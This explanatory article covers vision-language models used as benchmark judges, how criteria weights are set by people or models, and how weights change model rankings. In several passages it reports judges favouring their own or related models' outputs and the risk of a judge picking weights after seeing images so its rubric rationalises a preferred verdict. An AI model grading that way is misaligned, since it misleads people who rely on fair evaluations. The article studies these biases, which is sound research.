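# Self-graded benchmarks in which a vision-language model sets its own criteria weights

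## How a vision-language model grades outputs, and who sets the weights

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4V, Google's Gemini and the open-source LLaVA. Papers also call these models multimodal large language models. In the published designs, an image encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors, a connecting module converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them alongside the text. A VLM can compare a caption with a photograph and report, for example, that the caption gives the wrong colour for a car. It can therefore serve as a judge, a model that scores or compares models' outputs. Many benchmarks of captions, generated images and open-ended answers now rely on VLM judges.

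A judge normally assesses several aspects of an output. The benchmark's designers usually decide how much each aspect counts, but some leave that decision to the judge. A benchmark is self-graded when the models it ranks include the judge or a closely related model.

### Why use a model as the judge

Human ratings are the standard for checking a judge, but they are slow and expensive to collect. In *MDMR-Bench*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eleven image generators on 2,390 tasks, each of which calls for a new picture built from several reference pictures, for a total of 26,290 images. Each task comes with roughly thirty yes/no questions, so grading everything takes nearly 780,000 answers, or about 3.9 million if five people answer every question. Zheng and colleagues used five people per question on only 200 tasks and four of the generators, and used Gemini-3-Pro to grade the full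 set.

Automatic metrics that take less compute existed before VLMs. Early image-editing benchmarks supplied a correct picture for each task and measured how far the output was from it. This works badly when many different pictures would be correct, as when the instruction is to put the jacket from one photo on the man in another. Other metrics, such as CLIPScore, need no correct picture. CLIPScore returns one number for how similar an image and a text are, but it can't apply a grading guideline or show which requirement the image missed.

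Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks*, compared CLIPScore with GPT-4V on captions that human experts had also scored. On accurate captions, GPT-4V's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.40, against 0.16 for CLIPScore (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). On captions with a planted error, such as the wrong make of car, the correlations were 0.69 for GPT-4V and 0.10 for CLIPScore. The sample was only 100 images, but the gap is large.

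### Three judging formats

The simplest format is to score one output at a time. The judge receives the task, the output and some instructions, and returns a number. Each model adds one grading per task, so eleven models need eleven. Keeping the same standard across separate gradings is difficult. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had VLMs score answers from 1 to 5. Gemini gave scores around 4 most of the time and seldom used 1 or 2, which makes it hard to tell good answers from mediocre ones.

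In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. People find this easier than absolute scoring, and it seems easier for VLMs too. On captions, GPT-4V agreed with people 95% of the time when it compared pairs, and 86% of the time when Zhang and colleagues derived the winner from separate scores. But pairwise comparison requires more judgments, since eleven models make 55 pairs per task. The order of the two outputs can also affect the verdict, so Zhang and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the order swapped. An output won if GPT-4V chose it both times, or once with a tie; one vote each way counted as a tie. GPT-4V kept its verdict after the swap in 92% of the caption comparisons but in only about half of the comparisons between generated images.

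A checklist replaces the general question of how good an output is with many narrow ones, such as whether the jacket is the one in the second photo or whether the background stayed the same. The judge answers yes or no, and the score is the share of yes answers. Zheng and colleagues had four VLMs grade the same images with a checklist and with ordinary scores, and the VLMs agreed much more under the checklist on most of the aspects they graded. Agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, since they may share errors, but the human check gives some support, as Gemini-3-Pro's answers matched the majority of the five human raters about 85% of the time. Zheng and colleagues concede that taste, creativity and cultural nuance do not reduce well to yes/no questions.

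### Criteria, weights and the overall score

A criterion is one aspect on which the judge scores an output, such as accuracy or realism. A weight is the share of the overall score that goes to one criterion. With scores s₁, s₂ and so on for the criteria, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, the overall score is

S = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ

that is, each criterion score times its weight, all added together.

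*WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula. It tests whether image generators can apply knowledge that the prompt only implies. GPT-4o, a VLM from OpenAI, scores each image from 0 to 2 on consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, and dividing the weighted sum by 2 gives a final score from 0 to 1.

One WISE prompt is a candle in space, where a flame has no oxygen to burn. Suppose one generator returns a beautiful, photorealistic candle with an ordinary flame, which scores 0, 2 and 2 on the three criteria. Another returns a plainer picture of an unlit candle, which scores 2, 1 and 1. The WISE weights give the first image 0.30 and the second 0.85. With equal weights, the same scores give both images 0.67.

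The weights reflect what a benchmark is meant to measure. Niu and colleagues put most of the weight on consistency because they wanted to measure knowledge rather than beauty. Zheng and colleagues similarly gave general image quality only 0.10 so that the ranking would reflect skill in using references. They gave 0.25 each to consistency with the reference pictures and to composition, and 0.20 each to following the instruction and to leaving everything else unchanged. These choices are defensible, but another team could defend different ones.

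Some judges don't use such a formula. A VLM that only picks the better of two images still weighs realism against accuracy, but it doesn't output a weight for either.

### Four jobs

An evaluation with a VLM judge has four roles, which different parties can fill: choosing the criteria, setting the weights, producing the outputs, and scoring them. In the original WISE study, people chose the criteria and the weights, GPT-4o scored the outputs, and none of the twenty ranked generators came from OpenAI.

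That separation did not last on the WISE leaderboard. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reproduces scores from the leaderboard, still with GPT-4o as the judge, including 0.80 for OpenAI's own GPT-Image-1. Adding a model from the judge's developer makes a benchmark self-graded, even if its design stays the same.

Newer benchmarks often start with a judge from the same family as some of the models it grades. RISEBench++, an image-editing benchmark from *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), uses two Gemini models as judges. An OpenAI model ranks first, followed by Google's image generators Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2. Any bias toward Google's models was not enough to put them first, but the ranking doesn't rule out a smaller advantage. Sometimes a model judges its own outputs. In *UniCorn* (2026), a single model generates and interprets images,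 and also checks whether answers match the original instruction.

In *MDMR-Bench*, people set the five criteria and their weights, but Gemini-3-Pro both writes and answers the checklist questions. The benchmark also ranks Nano Banana Pro, formally named Gemini 3 Pro Image. Writing the questions gives Gemini-3-Pro some influence over the weights. Within each criterion, two general questions share half the score and all the detailed questions share the other half, so an aspect with three detailed questions counts for more than an aspect with one.

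Zheng and colleagues tested whether their ranking depended on a Google judge by repeating the grading with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The top three stayed the same, with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 first and two Google models behind it, and they conclude that it matters little whether the judge and the generator come from the same company. The stable order is reassuring, but GPT-Image-2's lead over Nano Banana Pro was 3.7 points under the Google judge and 5.2 under the OpenAI judge. Favouritism would predict a shift in that direction, though one such shift is weak evidence of it because two judges can differ for many reasons. The test also changed only who did the scoring. GPT-5.4 answered questions that Gemini had written, so any slant in the questions would have remained.

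Designers can also let the judge set the weights, sometimes without much thought. *World-To-Image* (2025) prompts its judge to score five aspects of a generated image from 0 to 10 each, then give an overall score as "a weighted or simple average". The judge can choose any weights. The required answer has a field for every score but none for the weights, so a reader would have to infer them.

| Arrangement | Jobs held by the judge or a close relative | Example |
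| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully separate | Scoring | Niu and colleagues |
| Relative in the ranking | Scoring, being scored | GPT-Image-1 on the WISE leaderboard, in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* |
| Judge also writes questions | Part of choosing criteria, scoring, being scored | Zheng and colleagues |
| Judge may pick the weights | Setting weights, scoring | The prompt in *World-To-Image* |
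| Fully self-graded | All four | No known experiment |

### From GPT-4V to current judges

The practice goes back to 2023, when OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to take in images. Zhang and colleagues tried the new model, GPT-4V, as an evaluator of captions, generated images, edited images and reviews with several photos attached. For generated images, they fixed the points in advance and GPT-4V only gave the scores. They allotted 40 points to relevance to the prompt, 30 to visual clarity and 30 to the accuracy of the objects, which amounts to weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

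GPT-4V's scores matched human judgment better on some criteria than on others. Zhang and colleagues took 70 prompts, each with a better and a worse image, and had people grade the images on the same scale. On relevance, GPT-4V's scores had a correlation with the human scores of 0.53 for the better images and 0.65 for the worse ones. On visual clarity, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.32, and GPT-4V tended to be too generous. For example, it gave full marks to a picture of a cat and two dogs, while people deducted points because two of the animals' faces were blurred. The weights may reflect what matters in an image, but they gave 30 of the 100 points to visual clarity, which GPT-4V could barely assess.

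A year later, Chen and colleagues built the first large test of VLMs as judges. They collected 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, had six VLMs produce about 17,000 responses, and compared the verdicts of eleven VLM judges with human annotations they had gathered. The judges scored single responses, compared pairs, and ranked several responses at once, which was hard for every judge. GPT-4V did best overall. In the pair comparisons, it agreed with the annotators 77% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included, but its 1-to-5 scores correlated with theirs at only 0.49.

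The models in this test judged a pool of answers that included their own, so Chen and colleagues could check for what they call egocentric bias, a tendency to score one's own responses higher and others' lower. They found a slight bias in GPT-4V and little or none in Gemini. At the time, this may have seemed the least of the problems they reported. For example, lengthening answers without changing their meaning raised the average score by 0.6 points from GPT-4V and 0.75 from Gemini, on a five-point scale. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) later found that every judge it tested favoured its own outputs to some extent.

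Most of the work since 2024 has gone into harder tests of whether a judge picks the output that people prefer. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 comparisons with expert labels. The best judges at the time reached 72% on it, where guessing would give 50%. A newer test, MMRB2, has 1,000 human preferences in each of four parts: generated images, edited images, conversations with images, and visual reasoning. In March 2026, a model trained for judging in *MJ1* (2026) reached 77% on MMRB2 overall, ahead of Gemini-3-Pro. On the part with generated images, *RubricRM* (2026) reports 74.4% for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from 70.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 72% in 2025 and 77% in 2026 come from different test sets, so they don't show a trend. Even strong judges still disagree with people on roughly a quarter of MMRB2's comparisons.

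*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) splits judging into ten subtasks, including resisting bias toward long answers and detecting errors in reasoning, and finds systematic weaknesses in existing judges. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) surveys benchmarks since 2024 and finds that they still do not critically examine how reliably VLMs judge.

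In nearly all of this research, the model only scores outputs. Studies of self-preference also have it judge its own outputs, but typically by rating or comparing whole responses without explicit weights. Research on how models set weights has mostly developed separately from both, and much of it uses text-only models. No known experiment has a VLM both weight the criteria and grade itself, so arguments for or against combining these roles must draw on studies of each one.

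## Ways a model can choose the weights

The simplest way to get weights from a model is to ask it for numbers. The model can also compare the criteria two at a time, and a formula then turns its answers into weights. A third method calculates the weights from how confident the judge is in each score. It also matters whether the model sets the weights before or after it sees the outputs. Most of the studies below involve grading images or captions, but the research on comparing criteria in pairs uses only text.

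### Asking for the numbers

*R2I-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether image generators can reason about a prompt, such as one for a bitten apple that has sat out for over a week. Each prompt comes with about twelve questions about the image. GPT-4o uses the prompt and a description of the correct picture to draft the questions and then give each one a weight from 1 to 10, before there is any image to grade. People limit the weights in advance: 7 to 10 for questions about reasoning, 4 to 6 for whether the image contains what the prompt asks for, and 1 to 3 for image quality. Expert annotators revise the questions and weights. GPT-4o then scores each image on every question, and the overall score is the weighted sum divided by the total of the weights.

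The limits guarantee that any reasoning question counts for more than any quality question. But the number of questions also matters, as in *MDMR-Bench*. Four quality questions with a weight of 3 each outweigh one reasoning question with a weight of 10. Annotators can correct an imbalance only if they look for it.

R2I-Bench also comes close to the fully self-graded arrangement. GPT-4o drafts the questions, proposes the weights and scores the images, and the two highest-ranked generators, GPT-Image-1 and DALL-E 3, come from the same developer as GPT-4o. They scored 0.77 and 0.71, against 0.45 for the best open-source model. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference in quality, but the study wasn't designed to detect favouritism. It compared the benchmark's scores with human choices using two other generators, and the scores matched those choices with an accuracy of 0.713, against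 0.694 for the next-best metric. That result is for the whole procedure, so it doesn't show whether the weights helped.

*VISTAR* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) leaves more to the model, using one language-model call per prompt to write all the questions and set all the weights. The questions fall into four levels, which cover whether the main objects are present, whether their attributes are right, whether the parts fit together, and whether the overall atmosphere is right. The level weights add up to 1, as do the question weights within each level. For example, a question with a weight of 0.25 in a level worth 0.4 has a weight of 0.10 in the overall score. Adding questions to a level makes each one count for less but leaves the level's total unchanged, which avoids the imbalance possible in R2I-Bench.

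The questions come in opposed pairs. For example, one question might ask whether the girl in the picture wears Hanfu (traditional Chinese dress), and the other whether she wears modern casual clothes. A VLM answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. The pair scores 1 if the first answer is yes and the second is no, and 0 otherwise.

Jiang and colleagues reuse the same questions and weights for every image made from a given prompt, so all generators are judged by the same standard. But the scoring runs without human intervention, so a badly weighted questionnaire distorts the scores of all those images. The scores agreed with human choices 85.9% of the time on average across style fusion, cultural fidelity and the accuracy of materials, but this doesn't show how much the weights contributed. For a separate metric, on how well an image portrays its characters, Jiang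 and colleagues tuned the weights of head count, posture and facial expression to match human choices as closely as possible, instead of asking a model for them.

### Setting the weights after seeing the images

*RubricRM*, from August 2026, reverses the order. It trains VLMs to pick the better of two images, with separate models for generated and edited pictures. The VLM receives the prompt and both candidate images, plus the original picture if the task is an edit. It then does everything in one pass:

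1. It works out what the prompt requires.
2. It chooses three to five criteria and gives them weights that add up to 100%.
3. It scores each image from 0 to 4 on every criterion.
4. It calculates the two weighted totals and names a winner.

In one example, the instruction is to turn a photo of a toy airplane into a classroom poster with four specified pieces of text. The model gives 40% to the accuracy and placement of the text, 30% to style and 30% to preserving the airplane. Image A scores 4 on all three criteria. Image B scores 4, 3 and 2, for a total of 3.10. The weights look sensible, but they did not determine which image won, because image A scored at least as high as image B on every criterion.

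Weights matter when each image scores higher on different criteria, as in one of the training examples. The prompt is for an overhead shot of a writer creating stories. The weights are 0.40 for camera perspective, 0.30 for depicting the theme and 0.30 for structural integrity. Image A scores 1, 4 and 0, and image B scores 4, 2 and 1, so B wins by 2.5 to 1.6. If the theme had more than half the weight and the other two criteria split the rest equally, A would win with the same scores.

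If a VLM sees the images before it sets the weights, it can choose weights that favour the image it already prefers, and the written rubric will look like the reason for the verdict. *RubricRM* doesn't test whether this happens. Seeing the images first can also be useful, because the model can focus on the aspects in which they differ.

The training data had the same problem in a stronger form. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the example rubrics, and its instructions included which image people had preferred. The researchers then discarded any example whose weighted totals contradicted that preference. Their aim was reasonable, since they wanted to keep Gemini's preferences from limiting the data, but the smaller models therefore learned from weights that Gemini chose after being told which image people preferred. The filter removes weights that lead to the wrong image, so it removes few weights in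 a case like the airplane poster, where almost any weights lead to the right one. A second stage of training gave feedback on the scores while holding the rubric fixed, so it could not improve the choice of weights either.

Setting weights separately for each pair of images also complicates leaderboards. The model may weight realism heavily when comparing images from generators A and B, but lightly when comparing A and C on the same prompt. A leaderboard can still count wins, but its ranking won't be based on a single set of weights.

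### Comparing criteria in pairs

The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s, replaces a single judgment about all the weights with a series of smaller judgments. Someone choosing a restaurant would decide whether food matters more than service, then whether service matters more than price, and so on. A calculation turns the answers into weights.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) adapted this for language models. Its method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), gives the model a user's prompt and a fixed list of criteria but not the candidate answers, so the model can't fit the weights to an answer it favours. For each pair of criteria, the model picks the one that should carry more weight, or neither. It makes each comparison twice, with the order of the two criteria swapped, and a criterion wins only if the model picks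 it both times.

ICW turns each win into a fixed ratio, α. If α is 2, the more important criterion should have twice the weight of the other. A tie, or a pair of contradictory answers, counts as a ratio of 1.

The candle in space from the previous section can serve as an example, although Yang and colleagues tested ICW only on text. Suppose a model judges accuracy more important than realism, realism more important than beauty, and accuracy more important than beauty. With α = 2, the comparison matrix is:

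| | Accuracy | Realism | Beauty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Realism | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Beauty | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each entry gives the importance of the row's criterion relative to the column's. The weights come from the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of weights that keeps the same proportions when multiplied by the matrix. One way to find it is to start with equal weights, multiply by the matrix, rescale the results to add up to 1, and repeat. The first round gives 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19. After a few more, the weights settle at 0.49 for accuracy, 0.31 for realism and 0.20 for beauty. These weights break the tie that equal weights left between the two pictures, giving 0.75 to the accurate but plain unlit candle and 0.51 to the beautiful burning one.

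The same calculation measures how well the comparisons fit together. Multiplying the final weights by the matrix makes each of them 3.054 times larger. This factor is the largest eigenvalue, λ. With K criteria, λ equals K if the comparisons are perfectly consistent and exceeds K otherwise. The consistency index is

CI = (λ − K) / (K − 1) = (3.054 − 3) / 2 = 0.027

Dividing the consistency index by the average index of random matrices for three criteria, about 0.58, gives a consistency ratio of 0.046.

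The ratio isn't zero, even though the answers form a clear order. If accuracy is worth twice as much as realism, and realism twice as much as beauty, accuracy should be worth four times as much as beauty. ICW records only a factor of 2 because it gives every win the same value. Yang and colleagues prove that this can't change the order of the weights as long as the answers don't contradict each other.

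If the model instead says that beauty matters more than accuracy and leaves its other two answers unchanged, the three answers form a circle. All three weights come out at 1/3, λ rises to 3.5, and the consistency ratio rises to 0.43. When the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, ICW shows the model its earlier answers and reasons and asks it to reconsider every pair. ICW keeps the new matrix only if the ratio falls.

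The model only ranks the criteria by importance, while α determines how far apart the weights are. People choose α, so they still set part of the weighting, though less visibly. Raising α from 2 to 3 would change the weights in the first example to 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14 without changing the model's ranking.

Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation. Ten criteria require 90 queries before any revision, and with GPT-4.1 the input ranged from about 40,000 to 186,000 tokens per prompt, depending on the benchmark. Grading more answers doesn't add to this, since they all share the same weights.

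In *AHP-Powered LLM Reasoning for Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Open-Ended Responses*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used the analytic hierarchy process with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but skipped the comparisons between criteria because the models tended to answer "almost the same". Instead, they had the models rank the criteria and filled in the matrix from the ranking, with a ratio of 3 whenever one criterion ranked above another. In ICW, a model that always answered "almost the same" would produce equal weights.

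He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, ask the model for more detail. It rates how much more important one criterion is than another, on Saaty's scale from 1 to 9. If the ratings are too inconsistent, a program adjusts the ones that fit worst with the rest, so the adjusted ratings are no longer the model's answers. A fuzzy version of the method replaces each rating with a range, which is narrower when the model reports more confidence.

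On JudgeBench, a set of difficult text comparisons, the fuzzy version raised the accuracy of a small judge, gpt-oss-20b, from 69.8% to 75.4% when scores were on a ten-point scale. The strongest judge, Qwen3.5-35B, reached 87.4% by scoring answers directly, and no structured method improved on that. He and colleagues suggest that strong models may already balance several criteria without being told to. But their baseline was a single overall score, so the gain for weaker judges may come from scoring criteria separately rather than from the weights.

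### A test of the weights alone

Yang and colleagues isolate the effect of the weights better than any of the studies above. They gave every method the same criteria and the same yes/no verdicts on whether each answer met them, and varied only the weights. GPT-4.1 set the weights and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite gave the verdicts. They measured accuracy as the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer received the higher overall score, counting each tie as half.

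| Text benchmark | Equal weights | Direct weights | Best other method | ICW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| RM-Chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| Chat-Hard | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.816 | 0.818 |
| Precise-IF | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.756 | 0.762 |

Asking GPT-4.1 for weights directly barely helped. The average gain over equal weights across the six benchmarks was 0.002, with a gain of 0.007 on RubricBench and a loss of 0.009 on RM-Chat. ICW gained 0.026 on average and came first on all six.

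Simple changes to direct weighting recovered some of this difference. Asking the model for coarse levels of importance instead of exact numbers reached 0.782 on RubricBench and 0.760 on RM-Chat. Averaging several sets of weights reached 0.756 on Precise-IF. Another method doesn't use importance, but reduces the weight of criteria whose verdicts tend to rise and fall together, so that an answer doesn't earn credit several times for the same quality. It came within 0.003 of ICW on ResearchQA and Chat-Hard, which suggests that much of the harm from equal weights comes from double counting.

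Making the comparisons separately seems to improve accuracy. When GPT-4.1 compared all the pairs in a single response, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 0.783 to 0.758, lower than with equal weights. Without the consistency check and revision, accuracy on Chat-Hard fell from 0.818 to 0.804.

These results probably overstate ICW's performance somewhat, because Yang and colleagues selected α and the consistency threshold for each benchmark. However, ICW beat the strongest alternative on average over four benchmarks at every α they tried from 2 upwards, so its advantage doesn't depend on a single value of α. ICW also beat equal weights when each of four other models set the weights. It is unknown whether the same would hold for criteria about images.

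### Weights from the judge's confidence

A system can also produce weights without asking the model how important each criterion is. *Multi-modal, Multi-task, Multi-criteria Automatic Evaluation with Vision Language Models* (Oi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) describes one such metric, HarmonicEval, which grades captions and other text about images. A VLM scores the text from 1 to 5 on correctness, completeness, clarity, fluency and conciseness, with a separate prompt for each.

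HarmonicEval uses the probability the VLM gives to each of the five ratings, not just its final answer. The average of the ratings, weighted by these probabilities, becomes the score for that criterion. Their standard deviation, σ, measures how uncertain the VLM is. The weight of each criterion is proportional to

σ^(−2(1 − γ)/γ)

and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. The parameter γ controls how strongly confidence affects the weights. At γ = 1, the exponent is zero and all weights are equal. At γ = 0.5, each weight is proportional to 1/σ², the standard way to combine several noisy measurements of one quantity. As γ approaches 0, the criterion with the smallest σ takes all the weight. The default is 0.75.

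Suppose a VLM is split evenly between 3 and 5 for a caption's correctness, and between 4 and 5 for its fluency. The scores are 4 and 4.5, and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. If these were the only two criteria, the default setting would give correctness a weight of 0.39 and fluency a weight of 0.61. At γ = 0.5, fluency would get 0.80.

The main weakness, as the example shows, is that the VLM's confidence in a rating doesn't measure how important the criterion is. Fluency is often easier to judge than whether a sentence describes a picture correctly, but that is no reason for it to count more. Human raters gave most of the texts in this study a 5 for fluency. If the VLM is equally sure of those ratings, the formula shifts weight to a criterion that hardly separates one text from another. Oi and colleagues argue that the VLM will be less certain about criteria that don't suit a task,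 so those criteria will lose weight. They also acknowledge that a criterion may have its own natural level of variance, in which case 1/σ² is not a good rule.

The weights also change from one text to the next, so two captions with identical scores on every criterion can receive different overall scores if the VLM's confidence differs between them.

Oi and colleagues tested the formula with GPT-4o as the judge, on four tasks where experts had picked the best of three texts. Average accuracy was 73.4% at γ = 0.75, 73.2% at 0.5 and 72.6% with equal weights. The 0.8-point improvement over equal weights is small for a test with 100 source items per task. At γ = 0.01, where the result depends almost entirely on the most confident score, accuracy fell to 57.7%. Confidence may be useful for adjusting the weights slightly, but it is a poor basis for setting them.

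### The case for adaptive weights

How much a criterion matters depends on the prompt. Accurate lettering is essential on a classroom poster but irrelevant in a landscape without text, so a single fixed weight for it would be too low for the poster or too high for the landscape. In the rubrics that Gemini wrote for *RubricRM*, text rendering made up 2% of the criteria for generated images but carried an average weight of 32% where it appeared.

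Equal weights have a drawback too. Yang and colleagues give an example in which an answer that names the wrong capital of France scores higher than a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

On the generated images in MMRB2, the larger of RubricRM's two models agreed with people 72.0% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the best earlier reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences). On edited images, it agreed with people 75.4% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the best earlier reward model and 74.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the much larger model that wrote RubricRM's training rubrics. On two other tests with generated images, it led the best earlier reward model by less than one point.

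A further experiment shows that these gains don't come only from the preference data. The researchers trained the same base models on the same image pairs but had them predict the winner without writing a rubric. For generated images in MMRB2, the larger model reached 66.4% accuracy this way, compared with 70.3% when it was trained to write rubrics, before the second stage. The rubric version was more accurate in eleven of twelve such comparisons across model sizes and benchmarks. But it names criteria, describes them, weights them and scores them separately, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one step. A version with the same criteria and equal weights would show what the weights add, but *RubricRM* doesn't include one.

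### Stable weights can still be wrong

If a model gave very different weights each time, its rankings would depend partly on chance. *RubricRM* checked this by generating five rubrics for each test item, with some randomness in the output, and matching criteria that meant the same thing. The weights of matched criteria differed by an average of 0.102 for generated images and 0.110 for edits. The similarity scores for the criteria themselves were 0.763 and 0.800 respectively, where 1 presumably means the same criteria every time.

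*RubricRM* describes the weight differences as small. The training rubrics had 3.9 criteria on average for generated images and 3.2 for edits, so a typical weight is around 0.26 or 0.31. If the reported difference is an average per criterion, it is more than a third of a typical weight. It also leaves out criteria that appear in one rubric but not the next. Changes like these won't affect a clear win but could decide a close one, and the analysis doesn't report how often the winner changed.

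Appendix B.3 of the same work compares rubrics written by different teachers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each wrote rubrics for the same 400 image pairs, again knowing which image people preferred. The overlap between two teachers' criteria averaged 0.534, ranging from 0.453 for Gemini and GPT to 0.608 for Claude and GPT. Gemini and GPT had no criterion in common for 16.5% of the image pairs.

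Three capable models explained the same human choices with criteria that overlapped by only about half. The appendix calls this substantial agreement and notes that different valid criteria can support the same preference. That is true, but it also means that knowing the winner isn't enough to determine the rubric. The analysis didn't compare the weights the models gave their criteria, or train new judges on the other teachers' rubrics to see whether the verdicts would change.

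Perfectly stable weights can still be wrong. A model that gives 40% to style every time has a weight difference of zero, even if people care mostly about accuracy. The consistency ratio doesn't detect wrong weights either. If the model in the candle example reversed all three of its answers, beauty would get 0.49 and accuracy 0.20, and the burning candle would win, but the ratio would still be 0.046. Training can also make a mistaken preference more stable. *RubricRM* lists inherited teacher bias among its limitations, and a judge that has learned Gemini's priorities will apply them consistently whether or not people share them.

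## How a change of weights changes a ranking

Wrong or unstable weights do harm only if they change the order of the models, and whether they do depends on the scores. Suppose a judge grades two image generators out of 10 on accuracy to the prompt, realism and appearance. Model A gets 9, 6 and 6, and model B gets 7, 7 and 9.

| Accuracy | Realism | Appearance | A's overall score | B's overall score |
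| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7.0 | 7.67 |

The first row uses the weights Niu and colleagues chose for WISE, and A leads by 0.9. With the same scores but equal weights, B leads by 0.67.

A is 2 points better than B on accuracy, 1 point worse on realism and 3 points worse on appearance. If realism keeps a weight of 0.2 and accuracy has a weight of w, appearance gets the remaining 0.8 − w, and A's lead is

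2w − 0.2 − 3(0.8 − w) = 5w − 2.6

This is zero at w = 0.52. A leads when accuracy has more weight than that, and B leads when it has less.

If the weight of realism can vary too, each possible weighting is a point in a triangle whose corners each give all the weight to one criterion. A wins in a smaller triangle at the accuracy corner. When realism has no weight, A needs an accuracy weight above 0.6, so the smaller triangle extends 2/5 of the way along that side. When appearance has no weight, A needs an accuracy weight above only 1/3, so the smaller triangle extends 2/3 of the way along that side. Its area is therefore 2/5 × 2/3 = 4/15 of the whole, which means A wins for about 27% of all weightings.

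That figure is based on treating all weightings as equally plausible, even one that ignores accuracy. People who build a benchmark usually have some idea of which criteria matter more. If accuracy must count for at least as much as realism, and realism for at least as much as appearance, A wins under 6/7 of the remaining weightings, or 86%. Even with that order fixed, the winner can depend on the exact weights. In ICW, the method from the previous section that turns a model's ranking of the criteria into weights, people choose the ratio α. With accuracy ranked first and appearance last, B wins by 0.22 if α is 1.5, and A wins by 0.09 if α is 2.

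### When weights can reverse the order

The same calculation works for any two models and any number of criteria. If dᵢ is A's score minus B's score on criterion i, then

S(A) − S(B) = Σ wᵢ × dᵢ

and the sign of this sum decides which model ranks higher.

If A is at least as good as B on every criterion and better on at least one, no term in the sum is negative, so no weights can put B ahead. *RubricRM*'s airplane poster is an example. Weights can at most produce a tie, by giving zero to every criterion on which A is better. If each model is better on at least one criterion, some weights put A first and others put B first.

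Under the formula, moving an amount t of weight from criterion i to criterion j reduces A's lead by t × (dᵢ − dⱼ). The difference between accuracy and appearance is 2 − (−3) = 5, so a shift of 0.18 from accuracy to appearance removes A's lead of 0.9. A shift from accuracy to realism would have to be 0.30. A swap is therefore more likely when the lead is small and the two models have opposite strengths. In *RubricRM*, the weights of matching criteria differed by about 0.10 from one run to the next. A shift of that size from accuracy to appearance would cut A's lead from 0.9 to 0.4, but it would overturn a lead of 0.45 between two models with the same difference of 5.

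With more than two models, one of them may be unable to rank first under any weights, even though no rival beats it on every criterion. Suppose model C scores 8, 6 and 7. It is better than B on accuracy and better than A on appearance. But A's and B's scores average 8, 6.5 and 7.5, which at least match C's on every criterion. C's overall score therefore never exceeds the average of A's and B's overall scores, so at least one of them always finishes ahead of it.

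### Hidden weights

Each weight in the sum multiplies a difference between scores, so a criterion on which all the models score the same has no effect on the order, however large its weight. Suppose a second judge also scores B above A for appearance, but gives them 8 and 7 instead of 9 and 6. Equal weights then give both models 7.33. Shrinking the difference to a third has the same effect on the order as cutting the weight of appearance to a third. A judge that gives nearly everything a 4 out of 5 on one criterion, as Gemini did in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, in effect lowers that criterion's weight.

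The problem predates AI benchmarks. *An Introduction to 'Benefit of the Doubt' Composite Indicators* (Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues, 2007) illustrates it with two measures of how much technology a country creates. The United States had 289 patents per million people and $130.00 in royalties per thousand people, while Sweden had 271 patents and $156.60. A plain average puts Sweden ahead, by 213.8 to 209.5. If royalties are instead expressed in a currency unit worth two dollars, the United States leads by 177.0 to 174.7, because the change halves the royalty figures and therefore their influence on the average.

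Even when every criterion is on the same scale, a criterion with a fixed official weight can matter a great deal in one comparison and not at all in another. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, had three university students of Korean language and literature grade 30 essays, six by school pupils and 24 by four language models. Their 100-point rubric had 16 criteria, including spelling and standard usage (10 points) and suitable register (5 points). These two criteria accounted for 45% of the language models' 18.35-point lead over the pupils. But spelling had no effect on the order of the four models, because all three readers gave every model essay full marks for it.

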